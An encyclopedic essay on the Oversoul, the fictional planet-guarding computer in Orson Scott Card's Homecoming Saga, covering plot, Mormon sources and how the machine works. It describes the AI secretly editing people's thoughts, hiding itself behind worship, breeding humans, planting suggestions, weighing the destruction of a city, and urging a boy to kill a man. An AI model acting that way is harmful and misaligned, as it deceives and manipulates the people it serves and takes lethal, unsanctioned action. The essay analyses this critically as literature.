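# The Oversoul in Orson Scott Card's Homecoming Saga

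## The novels, the planet and the people

The Oversoul is a computer that guards the planet Harmony in the Homecoming Saga, a series of five science fiction novels by the American writer Orson Scott Card. For forty million years it has kept the people there from destroying themselves, mainly by making them forget dangerous ideas. They worship it as a god without knowing that it is a machine. When the story opens, the Oversoul has begun to fail, and it chooses one family to carry it back to Earth.

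Card published the first volume of the series, *The Memory of Earth*, in 1992, *The Call of Earth* in 1993, *The Ships of Earth* in 1994, and the last two volumes, *Earthfall* and *Earthborn*, in 1995. A few lists date *The Call of Earth* to 1992, probably because it was published on 1 January 1993, the date given in Kirkus Reviews' notice of *The Call of Earth*. SF Encyclopedia's entry *Card, Orson Scott* also gives 1993.

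### Harmony and its guardian

Human wars made Earth uninhabitable, and the survivors scattered to some forty planets. *Penetrating the Heart of Mormonism*, a review of the first novel in the Mormon studies journal *Dialogue*, calls the catastrophe a nuclear holocaust. The refugees who reached Harmony wanted to make sure their descendants never did the same thing. They installed a powerful computer rather than try to change human nature, according to the publisher's summary in Wonder Book's listing of *The Call of Earth*. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Ships of Earth* says the computer's job was to keep the colonists at a fairly low level of technology. People on Harmony could go on hating and fighting each other, so long as they never acquired the means to do it on the scale that had ruined Earth.

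The founders left greed and ambition alone, but they did alter their descendants' genes so that the human brain could receive the computer's signals. The whole scheme depends on this change. It allows the Oversoul to block a forbidden thought by interfering with it, which makes the person grow distracted and forget it.

In Macmillan's extract from *Earthfall* (Chapter 1), the settlers' starships stand for forty million years under a protective dome at Vusadka, the first landing site, while the Oversoul keeps everyone away. More than a million generations live on Harmony in that time, whereas civilization on Earth had lasted fewer than ten thousand years. The builders designed the Oversoul to run for twenty million years, so it has run for twice as long as intended when its memory and power systems start to fail.

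In the blurb from Little, Brown, the British publisher, humans settled Harmony "nearly forty years before" the story begins. This is almost certainly a mistake for forty million, since in a longer version of the same blurb at Open Library the Oversoul disturbs "forty million years of social engineering". The difference matters to the story because the people of Card's Harmony lost all knowledge of the computer's origin so long ago that it has become a religion, whereas many people in a forty-year-old colony would remember it being switched on.

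Everybody on Harmony knows of the Oversoul. Women worship it as a goddess and men as a god, and this worship is part of ordinary life. In the opening pages of the first novel, *The Memory of Earth*, extracted on Worlds Without End's page for the book, the fourteen-year-old Nafai gets out of bed, kneels, slaps his bare thighs and chest, and offers the pain to the Oversoul on his way to the shower. People do not know that the deity is a computer their ancestors built, or that it edits their thoughts. The characters who learn this already pray to the Oversoul. In *Earthfall*, years after learning the truth, one of them tells it, "And to think I once thought of you as...as a god."

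### The people

The story starts in and around Basilica, a city where women govern and own the property. Marriages there are contracts that a couple can renew each year or let lapse. Nafai sleeps at his father's house because he has turned fourteen, and no respectable mother would board her daughter in the same house as a boy of that age.

His father is Volemak, a wealthy trader in exotic plants, who also bears the title of Wetchik (some summaries use only the title). His mother is Rasa, who runs one of the most respected schools in the city from her own house. Volemak has four sons:

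- Elemak, the eldest at twenty-four, leads caravans and is by common consent the natural leader among the brothers. He comes home in the first chapter after 128 days on the road and mentions that he has probably killed a robber with a pulse, a light-weapon meant for hunting. Nafai is shocked that anyone would turn one on a person.
- Mebbekew, the second, is a pleasure-seeker and would-be actor who follows Elemak's lead.
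- Issib, disabled since before birth, gets about with "floats" that lift his limbs, and his studies give the first hint that something is interfering with people's thinking.
- Nafai, the youngest, is clever, well-meaning and bad at knowing when to stop talking. The Oversoul chooses him to lead, and Elemak never forgives him for it.

Elemak and Mebbekew are only half-brothers to the younger two, who are Rasa's sons.

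The sisters Luet and Hushidh grow up as charity cases in Rasa's school, not knowing who their parents were. Luet, thirteen when the story begins, is the Waterseer of Basilica, and the city's women take her prophetic dreams as messages from the Oversoul. She later marries Nafai. Hushidh, the elder, sees the loyalties between people as cords of light, and marries Issib. Shedemei is a brilliant geneticist whom the expedition needs for her skill with plants and animals. Zdorab, the servant from whom Nafai obtains the Index (a device through which people can question the Oversoul directly), becomes its most adept user and marries Shedemei. Gaballufix, Rasa's former husband and Elemak's half-brother through their mother, is the strongman trying to take over Basilica. Moozh is an ambitious foreign general who, according to the publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's, has won control of an army by using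 forbidden technology.

So many gifted people turn up around one household because the Oversoul has been steering people into matches for generations, so that their descendants would hear it more clearly. Hushidh knows this by the time of *Earthfall*. She is often glad of the attention, but at other times she resents that the Oversoul did not leave them to work out their own lives.

### The story, volume by volume

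Card planned five volumes from the start. *Penetrating the Heart of Mormonism*, written when the first book was still expected in 1991, lists the other four under working titles such as *The Promise of Earth* and *The People of Earth*.

In *The Memory of Earth*, the Oversoul sends Volemak a vision of destruction, while Nafai and Issib discover the blocks and start to resist them. Gaballufix plots to have Volemak killed, and the family flees into the desert. The brothers then go back to the city for the Index, and Nafai kills Gaballufix to get it.

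In *The Call of Earth*, Moozh easily captures Basilica, apparently ruining Nafai's hope of getting his extended family out. People have also begun to receive strange dreams from the Keeper of Earth, the unknown power on which the builders modelled the Oversoul. By the end, the Oversoul has got its chosen party out of the city and on the road.

*The Ships of Earth* covers the trek. The travellers quarrel from the beginning, with Elemak's side against Nafai's. They spend eight years raising children in Dostatok, a village of their own. Nafai then finds and opens Vusadka, where six starships are waiting, according to Kirkus Reviews. The Oversoul gives him the cloak of the starmaster, a device that links its wearer closely to the computer and provides protection and authority.

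In *Earthfall* the party gets one ship working with parts stripped from the others and names it Basilica. The Oversoul loads a complete copy of itself into the ship's computers, according to Barnes & Noble's listing of the novel. Luet thinks of the journey in one passage as a hundred years asleep and in another as a voyage of ten years. Midway through the journey, the feud between Nafai and Elemak turns violent again, and it is still unresolved when they land. On Earth they find two intelligent species that evolved while humans were away: the diggers, who live underground, and the winged angels.

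*Earthborn* is set five hundred years later. Nations now descend from the followers of Nafai or of Elemak, and humans, diggers and angels have still not learned to live together. Shedemei is the only one of the original travellers still alive. She now wears the cloak and has spent most of the centuries in suspended animation aboard the orbiting Basilica, with the Oversoul for company whenever she wakes. She goes down to the surface, founds a school and works to prevent a political disaster. The influence of the Keeper, which Kirkus Reviews describes as a sort of planetary consciousness, is felt everywhere, but neither she nor the Oversoul has been able to locate it.

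### The scripture underneath

Card, a Latter-day Saint, patterned the series on the Book of Mormon, which Joseph Smith published in 1830 and which Card's church holds as scripture alongside the Bible. In the Book of Mormon's opening book, 1 Nephi, God warns a man named Lehi to leave Jerusalem. Lehi takes his family into the wilderness and sends his four sons back for a set of brass plates, and one of them, Nephi, kills the plates' owner, Laban. The two eldest, Laman and Lemuel, resent Nephi and rebel. Eventually they all cross the sea to a promised land.

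Nafai corresponds to Nephi, Volemak to Lehi, Elemak to Laman, Mebbekew to Lemuel and Gaballufix to Laban, while the Oversoul takes the place of God. Small details match too. *Penetrating the Heart of Mormonism* points out that Basilica lies between two warlike powers, as Jerusalem did, and that Volemak recites a poem in the desert that names a river after his eldest son and a valley after his second. Christopher Smith, in *Sacred Sci-Fi* (2011), adds that the returning travellers land in Central America, where some who defend the Book of Mormon as history place its events. Card based the last volume on a much later part of the scripture, the story of the sons of King Mosiah.

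Critics differ on how obvious the series' Mormon content is. Eugene England (1997), in *Pastwatch*, thought the series "more fully veiled" than Card's *Alvin Maker* novels, which retell the life of Joseph Smith. The *SF Encyclopedia* describes the Mormon subtext as "very close to the surface". Both are probably right about different readers. Someone who has never read the Book of Mormon will see a family saga involving a computer and miss very little of the plot.

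The borrowing matters when judging the Oversoul, because Card took several of its most troubling choices from 1 Nephi, including its preference for a younger brother over an elder one and its wish to have a man killed for the sake of a record. These choices look different when a machine makes them. Lehi's God made the people he commands, whereas people made the Oversoul for a stated purpose, and it can break down. It also has to look for a higher power, the Keeper, which in the later volumes looks much more like a god than the Oversoul does.

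Card departed furthest from the Book of Mormon in his female characters. Christopher Smith notes that it bothered Card that the book names only three women. In the novels, nearly all the seers who hear the Oversoul are female. Luet and Hushidh have no developed counterparts in 1 Nephi, so Card invented their views of the Oversoul, whereas he adapted Nafai's obedience and Elemak's rebellion from the scripture.

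Some Latter-day Saint readers called Card's retelling plagiarism. In 1993 he published an open letter to those who had made the charge against *The Memory of Earth*, and England (1994) reviewed the letter together with the novels in *Orson Scott Card*. Most of what can be said about its contents comes from fans. In *Orson Scott Card's Homecoming series = Book of Mormon?*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, one poster describes a letter on Card's website in which he openly says that he based the books on the scripture and argues that this is not plagiarism. Another recalls a friend who wrote to Card with the same question and received a form letter, which suggests that the question came up often. The charge was odd, at least in the legal sense, because the Book of Mormon dates from 1830. The complaint was presumably about respect, or about Card's failure to tell outsiders what they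 were reading. The *Dialogue* reviewer did not share this concern and assumed that Card wanted his readers to notice the source.

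## How the Oversoul keeps wars small

The Oversoul keeps wars small by stopping people from thinking of the tools needed to fight large ones. It has to notice an idea forming in someone's mind, recognise where it could lead, and disrupt it before the person builds anything or tells anyone else. Doing this across a whole planet without people noticing takes several pieces of machinery, one of them inside the human body.

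### How a thought gets lost

The Oversoul observes Harmony through many satellites, which also carry its signals to the people below, and it keeps a record of what happens there. It works the same way on a smaller scale after the journey to Earth. In the prologue to *Earthborn*, which appeared in Polish in Card's *Dzieci Ziemi* (2017), the ship's computer collects and stores information from satellites placed around the planet. It has forgotten nothing, but it has far less power to interfere there than it had on Harmony.

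Everyone on Harmony can receive the Oversoul's signals because of a genetic change inherited from the first settlers. Most people never notice its effect, as IGC Publishing points out in a review of *The Memory of Earth*. The change also lets the Oversoul receive people's thoughts. When Luet quarrels with the Oversoul in *Earthfall*, she says some things aloud and only thinks others, and the Oversoul answers both. She explains that talking aloud makes her thoughts clearer.

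With these pieces in place, a block goes roughly as follows. Suppose a trader who is tired of loading camels starts to wonder whether a box could roll along the ground. The Oversoul picks up the thought and interferes with it. The trader's attention slides to something else, and by the time it returns to the camels the idea has gone. Nobody punishes the trader, who has nothing to resent, having no memory of the idea. Contributors to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, describe the effect as sudden stupidity or forgetfulness that lasts until the person moves on. They add that pushing through it takes a lot of willpower, as Nafai and Issib discover. (The wiki is useful for details but needs some care, since its page on the series sets the story four million years in the future instead of forty.)

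The Oversoul can apparently use the same method against a plan that involves no technology. Early in *The Ships of Earth*, Rasa is riding through the desert and refuses to worry about bandits. If any think of coming near, she says, "the Oversoul will make them forget the idea." Shedemei is less sure, and remarks that the Oversoul has a far from perfect record of keeping them out of danger. Rasa is a believer, so her confidence is weak evidence of how often the method works. But she assumes that the Oversoul can make a robber forget a planned robbery, which would mean that it lets most robberies happen.

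The Oversoul also controls the knowledge stored in computers and libraries. Otherwise, anyone who looked up a wagon in an old encyclopedia would get the idea back, however often the Oversoul took it away. The blurb at Worlds Without End mentions its "control of the data banks" alongside its interference in people's thoughts. Zdorab later becomes the best user of the Index, partly by finding back doors around the loops and blocks in the Oversoul's programming. At one point, those loops and blocks trap the Oversoul itself.

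The Oversoul can also put thoughts into people's minds. When it wants something done, it sends dreams, visions or a voice to those sensitive enough to receive them. According to Smith, the messages arrive as raw information, which the receiving brain turns into words and pictures. The person may find it hard to tell a message from a thought of their own. Shedemei, for example, dreams that she is floating through the air and scattering seeds, and the desert below turns into forest and meadow full of animals. The Oversoul actually wants her, as a geneticist, to look after a camel train of seeds and embryos for Earth.

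The transfer has limits. When the travellers need to hunt with bows, which they have never learned to use, they ask the Oversoul for help. It sends them muscle memory instead of stored knowledge, which, according to TV Tropes, would help no more than reading about archery, because they would still have to practise.

### Where the machine is

Publishers' blurbs often put the Oversoul itself in space. Open Library and the blurb on Hachette's British website place it "high in orbit", and the blurb at Worlds Without End has it in orbit when it discovers that its memory is failing.

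The Oversoul is on the ground in Card's novels. In *Earthfall*, Luet lives at Vusadka, which she thinks of as "this place where the Oversoul actually lived", and she hears its voice far more easily there than she ever did in Basilica. She is well placed to know, since by then she argues with the machine at night. The novel is better evidence than a blurb, and the blurb writers who place the Oversoul elsewhere probably confused the computer with its satellites. The location also gives the Oversoul a second reason to keep everybody away from the large island where the starships stand, because it would be protecting itself as well as the ships.

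The Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity describes the artificial intelligence in *Earthborn* as orbiting Earth aboard the *Basilica* with the sleeping Shedemei. This is the copy the Oversoul made of itself for the voyage.

### What people may build

Harmony combines the ancient and the futuristic, so someone may own a computer but need a camel to move it. The notes on *The Memory of Earth* in a reader's book catalogue at the University of Michigan describe Harmony as pioneer life and feudalism with some technology, and list wheeled vehicles, wagons and gunpowder among the things it lacks.

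| | The Oversoul permits | The Oversoul blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | riding, pack animals | wagons, cars, aircraft |
| Communication | computers that link up near a city | instant messages over long distances |
| Weapons | blades, bows, the hand-held pulse | gunpowder, biological weapons |
| Science | computers, genetic engineering, Issib's floats | spaceflight |

The Oversoul allows or blocks a technology based on its reach, meaning how far away and how many people at once someone can affect with it. How advanced the device is hardly matters. Issib's floats are far beyond anything on twentieth-century Earth, but they lift one person and work only in Basilica and around the starships. Shedemei's computer can link up with Basilica and guide her home, but her party is already out of range after less than a day's travel.

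The pulse fits the pattern too. At its lowest setting it cooks meat, and at its highest it can blow a person apart at close range, but its range is only about a quarter of that of a good bow. Sunlight recharges the battery, and people know how to make new pulses but not how to repair them. TV Tropes suggests that the Oversoul tolerates advanced personal weapons because they leave the strong with little advantage over the weak, and that it forbids the wheel because wheels help build empires big enough to commit genocide.

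### An army without wheels or radio

Some arithmetic shows why. The figures here are illustrative and not Card's. Suppose a soldier eats a kilogram of grain a day and sets out carrying ten days' worth. A pack horse carries 100 kilograms and, where there is no grazing, eats five kilograms of grain a day. If the army has *r* horses for every soldier, its food will last

$$\frac{10 + 100r}{1 + 5r}\ \text{days.}$$

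Without horses, an army can carry enough food for ten days. One horse for every five soldiers raises that to fifteen days, and one for every soldier raises it to about eighteen. More horses never bring it to twenty, because a horse eats its entire load in twenty days. At twenty kilometres a day, the army cannot get 400 kilometres from its last granary, even if nobody plans to come back.

If the same army has wagons, and a horse can pull three times what it can carry, then with one horse for every five soldiers the food lasts thirty-five days instead of fifteen, and the range grows from 300 kilometres to 700. The upper limit rises from twenty days to sixty. Wagons could therefore more than double the distance at which one state in that part of Harmony can attack another. This is why it matters so much, in the first novel, that Gaballufix wants Basilica to build war wagons for one of the empires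 on either side of it.

Armies can also steal food, which lets them go much further in farming country. But ten thousand soldiers need ten tonnes of grain a day, not counting what their horses eat. They have to keep moving to find it, and they can't easily return through villages they have already stripped. A small party doesn't have this problem. Elemak's caravan can be away for 128 days and reach a jungle city that nobody from Basilica has visited in years.

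Slow communication also makes armies hard to command. If the capital is 1,000 kilometres from the fighting and relays of riders cover 100 kilometres a day, a general who asks a question waits twenty days for the answer. Two armies on different roads can't adjust to each other's progress. A distant ruler has to hand the war over to a general and then worry about the general's loyalty. At the start of *The Call of Earth*, the Imperator whom Moozh serves cannot supervise him from the capital, Gollod, so every commander has to spend several hours a month with a priest, and reports of impiety go back to Gollod. From time to time the Imperator decides which commanders to keep and which to disgrace or kill.

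The Oversoul's bans slow conquest and make conquered territory harder to hold together, but they don't put a firm limit on how many people a war can kill. The Incas ruled a territory some 4,000 kilometres long without wheeled transport, by building roads with storehouses along them, and Mongol horsemen killed enormous numbers of people with bows. The bans do guarantee that no one can kill people all over the planet at once, the outcome the founders most needed to prevent after losing an entire planet. A massacre on one side of Harmony leaves the other side untouched, and probably unaware of it for months.

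### Violence goes on

The Oversoul prevents planet-wide war on Harmony, but not war in the ordinary sense. Within a few pages of their openings, the novels contradict the claim in the Worlds Without End blurb that "There is no war on Harmony."

In *The Memory of Earth*, robbers attack Elemak's caravan two days from home, and he shoots one of them. In *The Ships of Earth*, he tells Rasa and Shedemei to keep their voices down because anyone who hears them in the desert may rob, rape and kill them. He says robbers pray for groups like theirs, with more women than men and a lot of baggage. The worst case is in *The Call of Earth*, where Moozh kills the headmen of a dozen villages in one morning. The villagers then swear eternal love to the Imperator, and that evening the priest readily forgives Moozh.

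Ambition seems to predate the Oversoul's decline, although the same blurb describes men as only now "beginning to think about power, wealth, and conquest." Moozh's Imperator has a court religion, a network of informers and a private park full of tame animals to hunt, all of which suggest a people long familiar with power. The wars in the novels are getting bigger because the Oversoul is failing, but the founders never asked it to make anyone peaceful. As IGC Publishing explains, the Oversoul does not stop a murderer from murdering, but it does deny the murderer biological weapons and a quick flight to another city.

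### Twice its design life

The Oversoul has run for twenty million years longer than it was designed to. According to TV Tropes, its builders made the equipment self-repairing, including the parts that carry out the repairs, and the characters are amazed that more of it hasn't broken. But by the time the story opens, according to the blurb at Worlds Without End, the Oversoul is cut off from part of its memory and parts of its power supply are failing.

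As a result, the Oversoul's blocks weaken. People can now hold on to forbidden ideas they would once have lost, and by the third novel they are starting to make forbidden things, according to the University of Michigan catalogue's notes on *The Ships of Earth*. According to the wiki, people are also developing resistance. The two explanations are compatible, since a fainter signal is easier to resist.

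According to Open Library, Harmony will face catastrophic war within a thousand years unless someone repairs the Oversoul. This seems quick for a planet that has only just developed the wagon, but its people already have computers and genetics, and a lack of intelligence was never what kept them from other technologies.

The Oversoul responds by breeding people who can hear it better, just as a more sensitive radio can still pick up a fading station that nobody can repair. It began the matchmaking that filled Rasa's household with gifted people once it understood that it might break down before finishing its task. Kirkus Reviews describes the aim as humans capable of direct communication. Luet's experience at Vusadka fits this explanation, since she already hears the Oversoul well and hears it better still when she lives next to it.

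The programme had a second purpose, according to TV Tropes. Only sixteen adults set out for the ships, many of them already related, so their grandchildren would have to marry close kin. The Oversoul therefore spent thousands of years breeding out the recessive traits that usually cause trouble in such a small population.

The Oversoul needs better listeners for a mission to Earth, but they do much less for the job it was built to do. A family in Basilica that can hear every word will not stop a distant general from thinking about wagons, and the blocks no longer work on the people who most need blocking. The wiki mentions a fallback plan that would have dealt with this. If everything else failed, the Oversoul would destroy Basilica, where people are most receptive, so that the survivors would scatter and carry their genes to the rest of the planet. The plan would have taken many generations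 to have much effect, and there were at most a thousand years left to carry it out.

### What the founders assumed

The founders assumed that people would go on hating, robbing and killing each other, and built a system that would work anyway. This is the soundest part of the design, because there must have been many bad rulers and unwise generations over forty million years.

The founders also hoped that people would evolve beyond their violent instincts, which went much less well. IGC Publishing describes the Oversoul as a way of limiting the damage while people tried to do this, and says the settlers vowed not to return to Earth until they had tamed those instincts. But nothing in the machine works towards this. The Oversoul doesn't reward gentleness, and when it finally starts to breed people, it selects for how well they receive its messages. The founders seem to have expected people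 to become less violent with time. More than a million generations later, Elemak, the natural leader among Volemak's sons, shoots a robber and never goes back to see whether he killed him.

The biology is also doubtful. Someone born with a mutation that disabled the receiver would have a large advantage on Harmony, because they could think of a cart when their neighbors could not. They should grow rich and have many descendants. Over a million generations, natural selection should have eliminated the receiver, unless the Oversoul had been maintaining it from the start.

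Deciding which ideas are dangerous is also difficult. A wagon that supplies an army can also take grain to a famine, so banning wagons hinders relief as much as war. Genetics is a more alarming case. The Oversoul permits it but blocks biological weapons, so it must judge what each geneticist intends. That is reasonable while it can still read and interrupt their thoughts. But as the blocks fail, the planet still has working laboratories, where someone could make a plague with far less effort than inventing the aeroplane would take.

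The most serious weakness is that nobody remembers the ban. The founders had good reason to hide it, because every ambitious prince could have used a public list of forbidden inventions to learn where to look, and over millions of years one of them would have found a way around the Oversoul. People also can't deliberately defy a rule they have never heard of. And since no human institution has lasted even ten thousand years, the founders could hardly have trusted a priesthood or a treaty to keep the secret for twenty million years.

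But people learn nothing from a ban they don't know about. With the pulse, a hunting weapon, they have an ordinary moral rule, which they maintain without help from a satellite. Nafai and others are shocked at the thought of using it on a person, and when Elemak breaks the rule, Nafai knows he has broken it. People have no such rule about wagons. Because the Oversoul removed the thought each time it appeared, no one ever had to argue about whether moving an army quickly was a good idea, or made a law or treaty about it. When the block lapses, the wagon appears as a clever new invention, and no tradition makes anyone wary of it.

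The block also doesn't lapse for everyone at once. The first commander who can remember a forbidden idea will face enemies who still forget it whenever it occurs to them. They can't copy the new weapon or plan against it, and may have trouble thinking about what has just defeated them. The Oversoul protected the weak from this kind of advantage for forty million years, but its partial failure now creates one.

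## Nafai and Issib find that their thoughts are being blocked

In *The Memory of Earth* (1992), Issib and his younger brother Nafai discover that something is interfering with their thoughts, working together with little more than a computer library.

### The discovery

Before Nafai and Issib discover that their thoughts are being blocked, their father, Volemak, has a vision of destruction on the road to Basilica. Elemak and Mebbekew turn against him, while Nafai tries to understand what he saw. *Penetrating the Heart of Mormonism* calls Issib "passively loyal". That may describe how he treats his father, but it understates his role in the discovery, which starts with his studies.

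Issib realises from those studies that the Oversoul is stopping people from thinking about certain subjects. According to one reader's notes in a personal book catalogue, he and Nafai learn things from the computer library. But one clue that troubles Nafai comes from ordinary speech. As a reader pointed out on Goodreads in January 2025, his language has words for things that no longer exist, as any old language does, but also words for things that supposedly never existed.

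Outside the library, Gaballufix is campaigning for Basilica to side with Potokgavan, one of its two powerful neighbours, against the Gorayni, the empire Moozh serves, and to build war wagons for its new ally. The wagon is a new invention, and the Oversoul should have stopped it. The campaign also makes the blocking easier to discover. When nobody in the city could think about wheels, someone who lost the idea of a wagon had no way to learn that he had lost it. Now that a politician is arguing for wagons in public, anyone who forgets the idea keeps hearing it from other people. The fifth chapter of *The Memory of Earth* is titled "Wheels".

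The brothers then deliberately try to hold on to forbidden thoughts, which takes great willpower. Another Goodreads reviewer describes minds going fuzzy at the thought of something like an aeroplane. Because everybody's mind goes fuzzy sometimes, the block feels like a failing of one's own. Nafai and Issib are clever and used to study, so they have reason to be surprised when they can't keep the idea of a cart in mind.

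Their resistance works, and through it they learn that the Oversoul is in trouble. It stops fighting them and begins to work with them, and Nafai starts to hear its voice in his mind. (TV Tropes has a different order, in which Nafai hears the voice first and learns what the Oversoul is afterwards, with Issib's help. The chapter titles fit the resistance coming first, since "Wheels" and "Enemies" precede "Prayer".)

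### Checking a mind with the same mind

Anyone who suspects that something is interfering with his thinking has to use that same thinking to investigate. The block makes this harder by erasing both the thought and his memory of it, so it seems to him that he was thinking about camels all along.

The blocks resemble the blind spot in each human eye, where the optic nerve leaves the retina. Nobody sees a hole there because the brain fills it in. To find it, you close one eye, stare at a cross on a sheet of paper, and move the paper until a dot beside the cross vanishes. You know the dot is still there, so the gap must be in your vision. The Oversoul is no better than the brothers at noticing such gaps, since its own blocks trap it too at one point.

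The brothers need a trace of the forbidden idea that remains when their attention drifts away from it. They also need the Oversoul not to block the thought that they keep losing an idea. That thought doesn't involve wagons and threatens nobody, so a machine that watches for dangerous technology might well allow it. If so, the founders left a gap in the Oversoul's design, although the Oversoul may instead be missing things because it is failing.

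A leftover word can be evidence that the Oversoul has hidden something, because people pass words on by speaking, outside the data banks it controls. A single word proves little, since English has "unicorn" and "dragon" for animals that never existed. A cluster of dull technical words would be much harder to explain as myth, because hardly anybody would make up something like a name for the pin that keeps a wheel on its axle for pleasure. A missing word is weaker evidence than a leftover one, since only someone who already had the idea of a wheel would notice that the language had no word for it.

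Still, it is strange that any word should last forty million years, when languages on Earth become unrecognisable within a few thousand. According to TV Tropes, Elemak observes that the languages around Basilica are virtually identical, all of them fairly recent descendants of Russian. Something seems to have kept them from changing. It was most likely the Oversoul, the computer that keeps the libraries, and if so, it has been preserving the evidence against itself.

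The complete absence of a subject from a library can also be evidence that someone removed it. Historians distrust arguments from silence because records burn and rot, but fire and damp would have spared some books on wheels and destroyed many on camels too. A complete absence suggests that either a single editor removed the subject or nobody ever had the idea. Issib can't tell which by searching a second archive, because the Oversoul controls that one as well. The leftover words help him more, since people who had never known of a thing would be unlikely to have a working vocabulary for it.

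Repeated forgetting comes closer to proof, provided that someone counts how often it happens. If Nafai ordinarily forgets one conversation in ten by the next morning, he would forget three particular conversations in a row about once in a thousand tries. If he forgets three in a row about wagons but none about the price of his father's plants, which is presumably no more memorable, ordinary forgetfulness is no longer a good explanation.

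Even that wouldn't tell him who was responsible, since an injury or disease can damage some memories and spare others. But no disease would block thoughts of wagons, aircraft, gunpowder and long-distance messages and leave genetics alone. Those subjects have little in common except their use in distant wars, which suggests a purpose. The brothers can't start from this pattern, though, because to see it they have to recover several forbidden ideas and keep them in mind together.

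Nafai can't keep the count himself, because when he forgets a conversation he also forgets to count it. Issib can tell him what he said yesterday, but Nafai then has to take his brother's word over his own memory, and Issib is receiving the same signals. If both have lost an idea, they will agree that nothing is missing, so comparing notes helps only when one of them still remembers it.

### Why a failing block is easier to notice

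Some invented numbers show how much this depends on the Oversoul's decline. Suppose both brothers hear someone mention a wagon, and the block has a probability *p* of wiping out the memory in each of them, independently, by the next morning. They can catch the discrepancy when exactly one of them remembers, which has the probability

$$2p(1-p).$$

If the block fails once in a million times, two brothers who compare notes every morning will need about 950 years for an even chance of noticing it. If it fails once in a hundred times, they need five weeks, and if it fails once in ten, they need four days. Their chance is highest when the block works half the time. It falls if the block works less often, because both brothers usually remember and an occasional lapse looks like ordinary forgetting.

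Nafai and Issib also have to lapse at different times, and the way the Oversoul is decaying may help with this. In a BookWyrm review of the novel, a reader named Levi describes the Oversoul's satellites falling out of the sky over millions of years. A thinning network would leave gaps that move across the planet, so a thought that Issib loses at breakfast might survive if Nafai has it at noon.

The decline would be too slow for anyone to notice by remembering a time when the blocking worked better. If it took ten million years, someone who lived to seventy would see less than a hundred-thousandth of it, and their grandparents would not have seen noticeably stronger blocking either.

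This failure rate makes it unclear, though, why nobody found the block earlier. The Oversoul must have begun failing once in a million times long before Nafai was born, and across a whole planet that would have meant constant failures. Perhaps people did notice, and it made them forget that too. A computer that can read thoughts could give special attention to a few people who had noticed the block, but it would have far more trouble with a politician whose followers keep reminding each other about wagons.

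### From defiance to alliance

The brothers begin by defying the Oversoul, which is understandable, since they grew up worshipping it and have discovered that it has been tampering with their minds. But their success in resisting it is also a sign that the Oversoul is failing. If two boys can hold on to the idea of a wagon, Gaballufix can too, and so can any general within marching distance of Basilica.

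This gives them a reason to help the Oversoul, and they can check part of that reason themselves. They can learn without its help that Gaballufix wants wagons and that Basilica has a hostile power on each side. Almost everything else they know about the danger comes from the Oversoul or from libraries it controls, including what happened on Earth and how close the Oversoul is to breaking down.

In April 2022 a Goodreads reviewer thought the book's central problem was why the characters should trust what a god reveals when they know that people built it. The reviewer felt that Card never addresses this. The complaint is fair, but the brothers have some evidence about the Oversoul's aims, because what it hides fits the purpose it was built for. A computer that wanted obedience for its own sake would have had little reason to hide the idea of carts while allowing knowledge of genetics. This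 evidence doesn't show that the Oversoul is right about how to achieve its aims, or that it would tell the boys if it were wrong.

They also get better evidence of the block once the Oversoul starts working with them. Their difficulty goes away when the Oversoul decides to remove it, so it was never just a lack of concentration. Kirkus Reviews says the Oversoul implanted the blocks in people eons ago, but the Oversoul could hardly have withdrawn a fixed implant for two boys in one city. Nafai later opens the place where the starships stand and helps to get one flying, so by then he must be able to think about spaceflight without losing track of his thoughts.

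The harder possibility is that the Oversoul changed their minds for them. It had a motive. According to the jacket text at Open Library, it had to give someone on Harmony back the knowledge of space travel, and therefore had to interfere directly with individuals. It couldn't keep blocking the people it needed. According to TV Tropes, it considered all four brothers as leaders and settled on Nafai last, after finding Elemak too selfish and headstrong, Mebbekew too stupid and Issib physically unfit. This suggests that its interest in the family went well beyond blocking two boys' thoughts about wagons.

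The Oversoul also had a way to manipulate the people best able to resist it. According to TV Tropes, it sent them a vision of what it wanted them to do, forbade them to do it, and counted on them to disobey. The wiki doesn't name the targets, but two teenage boys determined to think forbidden thoughts would have been ideal.

It is also odd that Nafai and Issib are the ones who break through. The Oversoul had bred their family to receive its signals clearly, so its blocks should work better on them than on almost anyone. Perhaps people with good reception can more easily recognise that a signal comes from outside. Or perhaps the Oversoul wasn't trying very hard to stop them. But Gaballufix gets past the block too, and it is hard to see why the Oversoul would have wanted war wagons. The Oversoul's general decay can explain the brothers' success without any plan on its part.

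The Oversoul could be too weak to stop Nafai's thoughts and still be strong enough to implant a loyalty in him. He resists when it tries to block him, but he wouldn't resist a suggestion that feels like his own idea. At fourteen, he has had almost no practice telling the Oversoul's suggestions from his own ideas. Smith cites a passage in *Earthfall* on how hard this can be, and by then Nafai's family has had years of practice.

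The alliance gives the brothers the freedom they had been fighting for, to think about whatever they like, but everyone else on Harmony stays under what remains of the block. According to TV Tropes, the Oversoul's main aim in going to Earth is to find out how to keep control of Harmony when its systems finally crash. Nafai and Issib are therefore helping to prolong for everyone else the interference they had refused to accept for themselves. The danger of war may justify that, but the conclusion is also convenient for the brothers because they have just become exempt.

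In *The Ships of Earth*, Rasa tells Shedemei that she, Nafai, Luet and Hushidh joined the expedition "willingly...more or less", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim about Nafai's first agreement to help. He had good reasons, and he could confirm the most urgent one by walking into the city and listening to the argument over wagons, but he couldn't confirm that they would have persuaded him without the Oversoul in his head. Issib is a slightly better test case, since he reached the block by studying and ends up on the same side. But he has also lived under the satellites all his life, and nobody on Harmony is outside their influence to compare him with.

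## Nafai kills a man at the Oversoul's urging

At the end of *The Memory of Earth* (1992), Nafai, newly allied with the Oversoul, kills Gaballufix at its urging. Gaballufix is a strongman who is trying to take over Basilica. Card titled the chapter "Murder".

### The return for the Index

After Volemak's family flees into the desert, the Oversoul tells him that his sons must go back for the Index, which Gaballufix holds. *Penetrating the Heart of Mormonism* describes the Index as a brass ball containing all the memories of Earth. According to Kirkus Reviews, the Oversoul wants the Index because it would let the Oversoul talk directly with everyone, not just the few people who can hear it in their minds.

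All four brothers make the trip and first try to buy the Index from Gaballufix, but they fail. Gaballufix has already plotted to kill Volemak and another leading citizen, Roptat, and to frame Nafai for the crime. Nafai later finds Gaballufix lying drunk in the street. The Oversoul urges Nafai to kill him, and Nafai cuts off his head.

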